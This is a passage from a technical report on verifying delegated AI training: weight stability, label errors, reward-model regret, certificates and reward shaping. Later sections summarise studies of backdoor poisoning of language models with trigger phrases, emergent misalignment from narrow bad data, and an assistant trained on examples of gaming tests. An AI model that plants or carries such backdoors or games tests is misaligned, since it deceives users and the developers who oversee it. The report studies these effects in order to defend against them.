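The limit is much lower if the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), because the gap then never grows as long as the learning rate is at most $2/L$. For example, suppose the loss for a single weight $\theta$ is $L\theta^2/2$. Its gradient is $L\theta$, so with $\eta L = 0.001$ each update multiplies the gap by 0.999, and after 10,000 updates the gap is about 1/22,000 of its original size. If the loss is $-L\theta^2/2$ instead, which is not convex, each update multiplies the gap by 1.001, and the gap grows as much as the worst case allows.

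The same reasoning applies to small errors in every update, such as rounding. If each update adds an error of at most $r$, the final gap is at most about $1{,}000\,r$ in the one-weight bowl, $10{,}000\,r$ for convex losses in general, and 22 million times $r$ without convexity.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, and nobody knows a reliable value of $L$ for a large one. Because $L$ enters through an exponent, the factor rises from 22,000 to about $10^{43}$ if $L$ is ten times larger than the developer assumed. A falling learning rate limits how much later gaps can grow. If the rate at step $t$ is $1/(Lt)$, a gap that exists before the first step can grow 100,000-fold over 100,000 steps, but one that first appears just before step 1,000 can grow only 100-fold. Hardt and colleagues combine this with the rare-deviation argument. If the developer trains the reward model on one comparison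 at a time in random order, a single wrong comparison has at most a 1% chance of coming up in the first 1,000 steps, which are the most sensitive. The two runs are therefore still identical after those steps with at least 99% probability.

The basic calculation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most training programs use momentum, a running average of past gradients. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) proved that on smooth convex losses, a constant momentum $\beta$ worsens the known stability bounds by a factor of order $1/(1-\beta)^{3/2}$, which is about 32 for the common setting of $\beta = 0.9$. But they cite a proof by Attia and Koren that for one accelerated method, the effect of a changed example can grow exponentially even when the loss is convex. A developer who wants to use the favourable bound therefore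 has to check that it covers the optimizer as well as the loss.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the calculation, which compares two runs that process the same data. In the delegated run, the model generates its own episodes, so once a small difference in the weights changes a single word of a response, the two runs are learning from different text. The effect of an error also depends on the algorithm. In an experiment with a simulated running robot in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), one sudden jump in the learning rate permanently ruined training with PPO, an algorithm that developers also use for language models. Two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, kept learning after the same jump.

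The factor of 22,000 is a worst case, reached only if the gap points in the most unstable direction at every one of the 10,000 updates. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of image and language networks on datasets that differed in one example. The distance between the weights grew less than proportionally with the number of steps, even where their theory allowed exponential growth, and they called their bounds pessimistic. The distance grew significantly faster when they put the changed example at the first step.

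Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied the start of training more closely. They made two copies of an image classifier, altered one slightly, and trained both on identical batches. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different solutions, meaning that a mixture of the two sets of weights performed clearly worse than either. The same changes had much less effect when made after 0.5% of training, which would be 50 updates in the delegated run. The distance between the copies didn't grow exponentially here either. Networks that had already been through one round of training were generally more stable, and the main model in the delegated run might be too. But on some language tasks, a longer first round made the second less stable.

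### Wrong records and group privacy

Differentially private training limits the influence of any one record, so it also limits the damage that a wrong record can do. For several wrong records, we can build a chain of datasets, from the correct one $D_0$ to the delivered one $D_k$, and change one record at a time. The definition applies at each link. With $\delta = 0$,

$$\Pr[M(D_k) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_{k-1}) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0) \in S]$$

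An $\varepsilon$ for one changed record therefore becomes $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ changed records. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $k = 10$, the allowed ratio is $e^{10}$, again about 22,000. If the reward model trained on correct comparisons had a one-in-a-million chance of being unacceptable, ten wrong comparisons could raise that chance to as much as 2.2%.

This holds even if someone deliberately falsifies the most damaging comparisons. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) applies the rule to attackers who tamper with several training points. The same holds for the main model, as long as the reinforcement-learning stage follows its specification and never uses the comparisons again.

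The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of errors grows. For the employee who reverses 50 comparisons, the ratio at $\varepsilon = 1$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is too large to be a useful limit. If $\varepsilon$ for the whole training of the reward model were 0.1, the ratio would be about 148, and a one-in-a-million risk would become at most 0.015%. For the careless contractor's 1,000 errors, the ratio is $e^{100}$ even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ helps but requires more noise or fewer updates, and both tend to make the reward model less accurate.

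A positive $\delta$ also grows with the number of changes. At $\varepsilon = 1$, ten changes multiply it by about 12,800, so a $\delta$ of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ becomes 0.6% after ten changes and exceeds 100% after 16. The developer also has to check what counts as one change under the definition. The noise calculation in the previous section was for a missing record, but a reversed comparison removes one record and adds another, so it counts as two changes. Ten reversals then allow a ratio of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

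These figures come from a general rule that uses only $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. A calculation that also uses the shape of the noise can give a much tighter bound. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) measures privacy with a single number $\rho$ and proves that it increases to $k^2\rho$ for a group of $k$ records, which is exact for normally distributed noise. In the single update with $\sigma = 5$, going from one record to ten multiplies the mean of the privacy loss by 100, from 0.02 to 2, and its standard deviation by 10, from 0.2 to 2. The loss then exceeds 10 only about 3 times in 100,000, so $\delta$ is about 200 times smaller than the 0.6% from the general rule.

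*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) gives a procedure that computes the group guarantee directly for full training runs with random sampling. Ganesh notes that a widely used software library sometimes returned an infinite $\varepsilon$ when applying the general rule, because of numerical problems. A developer whose first calculation shows no tolerance therefore has reason to try the direct procedure before giving up on the guarantee.

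### Close weights and close behaviour

The growth bound limits how far apart two sets of weights can be, but users care about what a model does. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is above zero, and a small shift in the weights can change any score by at most 0.05. The model will still refuse every request that scored above 0.05 before the shift, but it might comply with requests that scored between 0 and 0.05. If only one request in 100,000 falls in that range, an ordinary test would probably miss the change, but someone who searched for such requests might find them.

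Conversely, swapping two units in a network, together with all their connections, can change the list of weights a lot without changing the function the network computes. A large distance between weights therefore doesn't prove that a deviation did any harm.

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of distance in language models. They made two copies of each of several checkpoints (saved states) from the training of a 76.8-million-parameter model, changed one copy by a nominal $10^{-5}$, and continued training both on identical batches. At the most sensitive checkpoint, after 200 more steps, the copies differed on 35.7% of their top choices for the next token (a word or part of a word) and 16.2% of their answers on multiple-choice benchmarks. Only 0.8% of the texts they generated were identical. The average loss hardly changed. In one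 test the copies disagreed on 28 of 200 questions, yet both scored 56.0%.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to predictions on which the model was almost undecided. A tiny change can reverse such a prediction with almost no increase in loss, and when the model is generating text, it then predicts every later word from a different beginning.

Other checkpoints were far more stable. After 1,000 steps, the copies from a late checkpoint disagreed on 1–1.5% of top choices, compared with about 27% for the sensitive one. Liu and colleagues found both sensitive and stable checkpoints in all three training runs they tried, though the timing and size of the gap varied. Small changes to the optimizer's running averages had about as much effect as changes to the weights, so a check that compares only weights can miss a deviation that matters later. Across ten checkpoints of one run, the learning rate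 was a better predictor of how far the updates would diverge than the sensitivity score they had designed, which fits the role of $\eta$ in the growth bound.

The effect was smaller in a model with 1.485 billion parameters. Its copies disagreed on 2.3% of top choices after 1,000 steps, and 63.6% of generated texts were identical. When Liu and colleagues trained this model with another optimizer, Muon, the copies' weights moved closer together while the share of identical texts fell from 59.4% to 39.6%. In that run, the distance between the weights would have been a misleading measure of the change in behaviour. This is one model of moderate size, and much larger ones may respond differently.

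Repeating a training run can produce a different model even when nothing is deliberately changed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) twice repeated the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model, using the same starting weights and data order. They put the resulting models through the same safety training and measured how often each failed to refuse each of 3,212 harmful prompts. These rates had a correlation of 0.844 between models from separate runs with the same random seed and 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds, so using the same seed made little difference. The correlation was 0.985 between models that shared one pretraining run and differed only in the order of their safety training.

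A small numerical difference at the start of pretraining may therefore affect a model's individual refusals more than reshuffling the data near the end does. The delegated run is closer to the second case because it starts from a trained model, although Chang and colleagues' safety training did not include reinforcement learning. Broad measures seem to vary less. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and finds highly consistent training dynamics across seeds, apart from some outlier runs.

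### Loose checks and exact checks

How strict a check must be depends first on what the theorem guarantees. If it limits an average, such as the loss on new data, small numerical differences may be harmless. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with the smaller model, the losses of the two copies differed by at most 0.06 nats (the usual unit of loss), even when over a quarter of their top choices differed. Small differences could still break a guarantee about individual answers or about behaviour on rare inputs.

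The developer in the delegated run can then set an error budget. Suppose the theorem limits the chance of an unacceptable model to 1% and the developer is willing to accept 3%. That leaves two percentage points for deviations. If the developer allots one to errors in the updates, the chance of an error in each update must be below one in a million, so the computation needs an exact check. The other point must cover bugs in the code. A 1% chance of a bug in the reward code would use it up, and for a privacy guarantee a 1% chance of a clipping bug is far too high.

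This budget can't cover labeling errors, because no contractor gets all 100,000 comparisons right. The developer needs a theorem that allows a stated number of errors, and that number determines how strict the check on the labels must be. If training is private with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per changed comparison, and the developer accepts at most a tenfold increase in risk, up to 23 comparisons may be wrong. That is 0.023% of the total, so the check must still be very strict. A theorem that allowed 5% random errors would require checking only a modest sample.

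A loose check on rounding errors is enough when the loss is convex and the guarantee concerns an average. For a large network and a guarantee about individual behaviour, the growth bound gives no useful tolerance. The developer can then either reproduce the arithmetic exactly or find a theorem that holds for every run that normal rounding could produce.

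## Checking the labels

Since the 1980s, there have been theorems that hold even when up to a stated share of the labels is wrong. The allowed share depends on where the errors fall, which a developer who buys labels from a contractor usually doesn't know.

### Random errors and chosen errors

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, considered a learner that picks one rule from a finite list, such as a rule for recognising spam. One rule on the list is correct, but chance flips each label independently with probability $\eta$. They proved that the learner can simply choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. With $N$ rules on the list, the chosen rule has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples $m$ satisfies

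$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

The correct rule disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the labels. A rule with error $\varepsilon$ disagrees with a share $\eta + \varepsilon(1-2\eta)$, because where it is wrong it still matches the flipped labels. Noise therefore shrinks the difference between a good rule and a bad one by a factor of $1-2\eta$, and the number of examples needed to detect that difference grows with its inverse square. The learner needs 1.6 times as many examples at a flip rate of 10% as it would without noise, 4 times as many at 25% and 25 times as many at 40%. For a million rules, a target error of 5% and $\delta = 1\%$, the formula gives about 15,000 examples without noise, 61,000 at 25% and 380,000 at 40%. At 50% the labels carry no information, so no number of examples is enough.

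More data can therefore compensate for random errors. When 10% of labels are flipped, buying single labels for 60% more examples costs less than paying three people to label every example and taking the majority.

More data does not help once an adversary can corrupt enough of the examples. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) let an adversary replace each example, both input and label, with probability $\eta$. Once $\eta$ reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$, however many examples it sees. For a target error of 5%, this limit on $\eta$ is about 4.8%.

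Suppose two candidate rules differ only on invoices, which make up 5% of all email, and the adversary makes every replacement an invoice with the wrong label. At $\eta = 4.8\%$, correctly labeled invoices make up $0.952 \times 5\% \approx 4.8\%$ of the data, and mislabeled ones make up another 4.8%. The data then look the same whichever rule is correct.

The limit is lower still in the delegated run, because the contractor can choose which labels to reverse, even though they cannot invent prompts. If one kind of prompt makes up 5% of the comparisons, the contractor can make those labels useless by reversing half of them, which is only 2.5% of all labels.

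### Flipped preferences

A preference comparison differs from a spam label in that honest people can disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer response A to response B, and chance flips each recorded answer with probability $\eta$. The share of records that favour A is then

$$p' = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.2$, this gives 0.74. Response A still ranks higher, and the order of any two responses doesn't change as long as $\eta$ is the same everywhere and below one half.

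The noisy records make the preference look weaker than it is. A reward model that fits the true preference exactly would score A higher by $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ points, but one that fits the noisy records scores it only 1.05 points higher. This changes the trained model because developers balance the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the two responses start out equally likely and the penalty has a weight of 1, the best model under the true scores gives A 90% of the time, while the best model under the noisy scores gives it 74% of the time. Strong preferences shrink the most. At a flip rate of 20%, even a unanimous preference appears as 80%, so the reward model scores a response that nobody would choose as if a fifth of people preferred it.

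The formula becomes misleading when the flip rate varies between prompts. Suppose 3% of the labels in the delegated run are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, a true preference of 0.9 is recorded as 0.876. But if all 3,000 errors are in the 5% of prompts that ask about medicines, perhaps because the team that handled them misread an instruction, then 60% of the labels on those prompts are wrong, and the recorded preference there is $0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.42$. The reward model learns to prefer the worse response on those prompts. The average over all prompts is still 0.876, so a developer who looks only at the overall figures can't tell the two cases apart.

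### Low error and high regret

A small average error in the reward model can also do large damage because reinforcement learning changes which responses the trained model gives. A response that was rare in the labelled data becomes common if the reward model overrates it. Lukas Fluri and colleagues analysed this in a paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML. They measure the harm by regret, which is how far the trained model falls short of the best possible score under the true reward, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible scores. Regret is 0 if the model does as well as possible and 1 if it does as badly as possible.

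They call a training distribution $D$ safe if every model that behaves optimally according to a sufficiently accurate reward model $\hat R$ has regret below a chosen limit $L$. A reward model is sufficiently accurate if its average error under $D$, as a fraction of the range of the true reward $R$, is at most $\varepsilon$. If even one such reward model allows regret of $L$ or more, $D$ is unsafe.

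A reward model with a small average error on its training data can still lead to a trained model with large regret. In a one-prompt example, a user asks for something dangerous. Refusing has a true reward of 1, and every harmful answer has a true reward of 0. One harmful answer, written in an unusual style, makes up 0.1% of the training data. The reward model scores every other answer correctly but gives this one 1.1, so its average error is $0.001 \times 1.1 = 0.0011$. A model that maximises the score gives this harmful answer every time, so its regret is 1.

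Fluri and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some behaviour has a regret of at least $L$ and the situations and actions it involves have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ in the training data. No dataset avoids the problem if there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad behaviours that never overlap, because their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one of them must be rare. For example, a developer who accepts an average error of 0.1% has no safe distribution once there are 1,000 such behaviours. Fluri and colleagues argue that chatbots may well meet this condition, since a harmful answer can come in many languages and styles.

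There is also a positive result. If the training data cover every action $a$ in every situation $s$, the distribution is safe when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range} J_R}{\operatorname{range} R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $J_R$ is the total reward that a behaviour earns. For a single decision that repeats, the condition simplifies to $\varepsilon < \min D \cdot L/\sqrt{2}$. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a billion and the developer wants a regret below 10%, the average error must be below $7 \times 10^{-11}$. The paper shows that this bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt 2$, so a better proof could raise the allowed error by at most that factor.

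The penalty for moving away from the starting model protects less than one might expect. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 0.1 in the one-prompt example, and the starting model gives the harmful answer once in 1,000 times and refuses otherwise. The trained model will give the harmful answer half the time if that answer's score exceeds a refusal's by $0.1 \times \ln 999 = 0.69$. The average error is then 0.17%. If the starting model gives the harmful answer only once in a million times, the gap has to be 1.38, but the average error falls to 0.00024%. As the harmful answer gets rarer, the required score rises only slowly, while the error becomes much harder to notice. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version for training on human preferences. It applies when the starting model gives every response a nonzero probability and, for every prompt, gives at least one bad response a low enough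 probability.

These are worst-case results, with no estimate of how likely training is to produce such a reward model. Wrong labels can produce one, however. If the unusual style appears in only ten of the 100,000 comparisons and one labeller gets all ten wrong, the error rate is 0.01%, but the reward model has no correct example of that style to learn from. Whether it then overrates the style depends on how it generalises from similar responses.

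### Small numbers of poisoned examples

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of harmful examples into training data, often to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Researchers long measured the strength of these attacks by the share of the data that the attacker controls. By that measure, a larger dataset is safer because a fixed number of bad examples makes up a smaller share of it.

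Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is harmless but easy to measure. This behaviour did not appear with 100 documents, but with 250 it appeared in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

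The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples affected the attack's success far more than their share of the dataset did. A developer who tolerates a fixed percentage of poisoned examples and then doubles the dataset therefore allows an attacker twice as many, even though the attack may need no more than before.

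The evidence for the delegated run is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite work by Wan and colleagues in which as few as 100 poisoned examples gave chosen words a negative slant, which resembles the case of the employee who reverses 50 comparisons about a product. But those examples taught the model directly what to write. A preference comparison affects the model only through the reward model, where the attack seems harder. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites Rando and Tramèr's (2023) finding that a backdoor meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. In the delegated run, 5% would be 5,000 comparisons. A narrower aim, such as favouring one product, could well take fewer, but neither experiment tested this.

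It is also unclear how long a planted behaviour lasts. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive a commercial model's full safety training.

### Narrow bad data and broad misbehaviour

Bad labels can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code would sometimes praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than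 obviously wrong advice, so someone who only skims the labels may miss the more harmful errors. They also produced the effect through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward model trained on reversed comparisons might reward wrong answers in the same way.

The share of bad data needed to affect a model depends heavily on how one measures the effect. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples and saw broad misbehaviour only once the incorrect share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. But an internal feature they had linked to the misbehaviour was already active at 5%.

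Later experiments suggest that the lower figure deserves attention. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers as Python text, which resembled the insecure training examples, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code. They report some misalignment in this format even with 5%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

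Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, varied the share more finely. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. He replaced between 1% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones and measured how often the model turned down chances to gain more resources or influence than its task needed. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, compared with a model trained only on correct answers, and the rate of harmful answers to new medical questions.

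| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

The model seems to tolerate 75% bad data with reasoning on, but with reasoning off, the same weights score steadily lower as the share of bad data rises. The 4.7-point drop at 25% is smaller than the 8 points the test could reliably detect, so Kaplan cannot say whether 5% or 10% bad data has an effect in this setting. The study covers two small models.

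Misalignment rates of a few percent should be compared with a baseline. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, reports fine-tuning on two harmless preference datasets. After fine-tuning, 5.88% of coherent answers counted as misaligned with the dataset of aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% with the dataset of scatological ones. Fine-tuning on any unusual data may therefore cause some of the misalignment that appears to come from harmful data. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, repeated the original insecure-code experiment on an open model and found an overall rate of about 2%, mostly from two of the questions. The results of Dubiński and colleagues are harder to attribute to unusual data alone, because their rates were much higher and grew with the share of insecure code.

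All of these experiments add bad data to good, but Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding more good data does harm. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer only in German. Every request for a list came from a user called Michael, and the lists contained no German. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists requested by other users, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

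Their explanation is that the bad examples alone leave open what the German goes with, the name or the task of listing numbers. Training favours the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples show the same task without any trace of German, so the model attributes the German to the name. They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that the trained model shows is

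$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones. The constant $a$ describes how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task, and $c$ describes how hard it is to link the trait to the name. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%, and adding 100,000 very similar clean examples raises this to 76%.

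A more worrying version used examples in which the assistant games a test after being instructed to pass it at any cost. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When these examples made up a fifth of the dataset and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. A similar effect appeared in a small image classifier trained on some mislabelled digits with a white patch. Adding correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the share of other patched digits it misclassified from 9.8% to 60.5%.

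The experiments use small models and purpose-built data, but they undermine one natural way to check a contractor's work, which is to train a test model on the delivered batch alone and look for bad behaviour. A batch can pass that test and still do harm once the developer mixes it with the rest of the data.

### Correcting for noise

If errors are random and the developer knows the flip rate, the reward model can allow for them. Instead of the usual probability that A wins, $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, the corrected loss uses the probability that the labeller will record A as the winner:

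$$\Pr[\text{record favours A}] = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

In the earlier example, 74% of the records favour A. The corrected loss fits this when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = (0.74 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9$, which is the true preference. The corrected estimate is less precise than one from the same number of unflipped labels. At a flip rate of 20%, matching that precision takes at least 2.8 times as many comparisons, the factor $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ from Angluin and Laird's theorem. That minimum applies when people are evenly split. For a true preference of 0.9, the developer needs about 5.9 times as many.

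Using a wrong value of $\eta$ can do more harm than making no correction. Suppose the developer assumes 20% but the true rate is 10%. Then 82% of the records favour A, and the formula gives $(0.82-0.2)/0.6 = 1.03$. A probability can't exceed 1, so training keeps pushing the two scores further apart. The developer can estimate $\eta$ by including comparisons with known answers, provided labellers don't recognise them.

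The correction does not fix errors concentrated in one group of prompts. If the developer applies the average rate of 3% to the prompts about medicines, the recorded preference of 0.42 becomes 0.415, and the reward model still scores the worse response higher. Using a separate flip rate for each group of prompts would solve this, but only if the developer knows which groups to separate.

### Voting over parts of the data

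Another remedy limits the influence of each comparison and works whichever labels are wrong. The developer divides the 100,000 comparisons into 101 parts of about 990 each, trains a separate reward model on each part and takes a majority vote. The developer assigns each comparison to a part using only its prompt, so reversing its label cannot move it to another part and can change at most one of the 101 models.

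Suppose 81 models prefer response A and 20 prefer B. If someone reverses 30 comparisons, at most 30 models change sides, and A still wins by 51 to 50. The guarantee that no choice of 30 reversals could have changed the result is called a certificate. In general, a lead of $g$ votes withstands any number of reversals below $g/2$. The employee reversed 50 comparisons, so the certificate covers only pairs on which all 101 models agree.

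Reinforcement learning needs a score, and the developer can use the median of the 101 scores. With 30 reversals, the median stays between the 21st and the 81st score in the original order. If those are 1.2 and 1.9, the reversals cannot move the median outside that range. If the range for every possible response extends at most $d$ on either side of its original median, the response with the highest altered score is at most $2d$ worse than the best one by the original scores. This addresses the problem that Fluri and colleagues describe, because it limits the error on every response, including the rare ones. But models trained on different data also tend to disagree on rare responses, so the ranges there may be too wide to help.

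The method leaves each reward model only 1% of the data to learn from, and scoring 200,000 episodes takes about 20 million evaluations. Splitting the data into more parts would let the vote tolerate more reversals but leave less data for each model. With 1,001 parts, a vote of 551 to 450 withstands 50 reversals, but each model learns from only 100 comparisons. If only a few hundred comparisons mention the product, most of the models are never trained on one, and the certificate protects a vote cast mostly by models with no data about the product. Neither version certifies anything against the careless contractor's 1,000 errors. The result of the vote may well stay the same, since random errors partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed.

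### Relabelling a sample

A developer can also pay a second group of people to repeat some of the comparisons. The fewer errors the guarantee allows, the more comparisons they have to repeat. The group-privacy calculation in the previous section allowed 23 wrong comparisons. To be 95% sure that there are no more than 23, the developer has to recheck about 11,700 of the 100,000 comparisons and find no errors. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the employee's 50 reversals, the developer has to recheck about 5,800.

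These figures assume that a checker can recognise a wrong label, but often nobody can when the labels record preferences. If 90% of people prefer A, two honest labellers disagree 18% of the time. When 3% of the original labels are wrong, disagreement rises only to 19.9%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 3,000 repeated comparisons, even if the developer knew the exact rate of disagreement between honest labellers.

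Grouping the sample by subject makes the errors much easier to detect. On the prompts about medicines, where 60% of the labels are wrong, the two groups disagree 56% of the time, so a few dozen repeated comparisons are enough to reveal the problem. With 20 subjects and 50 comparisons from each, the check takes 1,000 labels. This works only if the developer's subjects roughly match where the errors are. A reversal that depends on a phrase or a writing style would be spread thinly across all the subjects.

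Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, so it may help developers choose which examples to recheck. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that such methods can find the examples that contribute most to emergent misalignment. The developer first has to observe the bad behaviour, so the method is better suited to tracing a known problem than to showing that none exists.

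### A certificate for selected data

A developer can keep only the part of a dataset that passes a test, rather than accept or reject the whole dataset. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) does this for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns only from recorded episodes. The method first trains a model on pairs of short clips, with each pair labeled only with which clip is safer. This model gives every recorded episode a safety score. The method keeps the episodes that score above a threshold, and a second program learns to copy them.

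To choose the threshold, Haroon and Fleming draw 200 episodes at random and check whether each exceeded its safety budget. They want a selection in which at most 25% of the episodes are unsafe. The method starts with the 15% of episodes that have the highest scores, which will include about 30 of the 200. With 30, the selection passes if 4 or fewer are unsafe, because the chance of finding so few would be under 10% if more than a quarter of the selection were unsafe. The method then lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last selection before the first failure. If even the first selection fails, the method issues no certificate. Haroon and Fleming prove that the probability of certifying a selection that breaks the 25% limit is at most 10%, whatever the quality of the safety scores.

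The method issued certificates for four of 15 simulated robot tasks. In repeated draws of the 200 labels, it never issued false certificates in more than 7.8% of draws. However, the guarantee does not mean that any given certificate is 90% reliable. On one task, the method certified a selection in less than 1% of draws, and all of those certificates were false. Haroon and Fleming therefore advise reading a certificate together with an estimate of how often the method would issue one.

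The certificate applies only to the data, so it doesn't guarantee how the trained program will behave. On a swimming task, the method issued no certificate and fell back on a cautious selection of episodes. Only 14.5% of these were unsafe, well within the limit, yet the program that copied them exceeded its safety budget almost threefold. Conversely, the trained programs stayed within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, including many without a certificate.

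A limit of 25% is also far looser than the tolerances that the delegated run needs. If someone rechecked 200 comparisons and found no errors, the same test at the same 10% risk could certify only that fewer than about 1.2% of all the labels are wrong, which still allows more than 1,000 bad labels. The test also requires the 200 answers used for rechecking to be correct. Haroon and Fleming took their answers from the benchmark's records, but a developer would have to get them from people who do not work for the contractor.

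## Checking that rewards were applied as specified

Even when labels are accurate, the reward code can apply them incorrectly. The code determines when a bonus starts and stops, which tasks a score applies to and how much of the model's output a grader can read. A mistake in any of these can mean that a theorem about the rewards no longer applies, even when every individual score looks reasonable.

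### A bonus that has to cancel out

Reinforcement learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so developers often add bonuses for progress. A careless bonus can change what the agent learns. If a delivery robot earns a point whenever it enters the right street and loses nothing when it leaves, it will earn the most by entering and leaving repeatedly instead of making the delivery.

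Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a type of bonus that avoids this problem. The developer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might measure how close the situation is to the goal. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. They proved that adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. Any other kind of bonus may change it, unless the developer knows more about the task.

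The proof adds up the bonuses over an episode that passes through the situations $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last terms remain. When the robot leaves the street, it loses what it gained on entering. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect which policy is best. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

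But most training episodes do end, and then $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains. Suppose there is no discounting, the starting potential is 0, and an episode can end in one of two states. The first is worth 1.0 and has potential 0, and the second is worth 0.8 and has potential 0.5. With the bonus, the first still scores 1.0 but the second scores 1.3, so the agent learns to prefer the worse state.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) solves this by treating the potential as zero wherever an episode stops. The last move then cancels the credit the agent has built up, and the scores return to 1.0 and 0.8. The rule also applies when the program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of moves, as in Brown and Young's mazes. The agent's state at the cutoff counts as an end state for that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in others.

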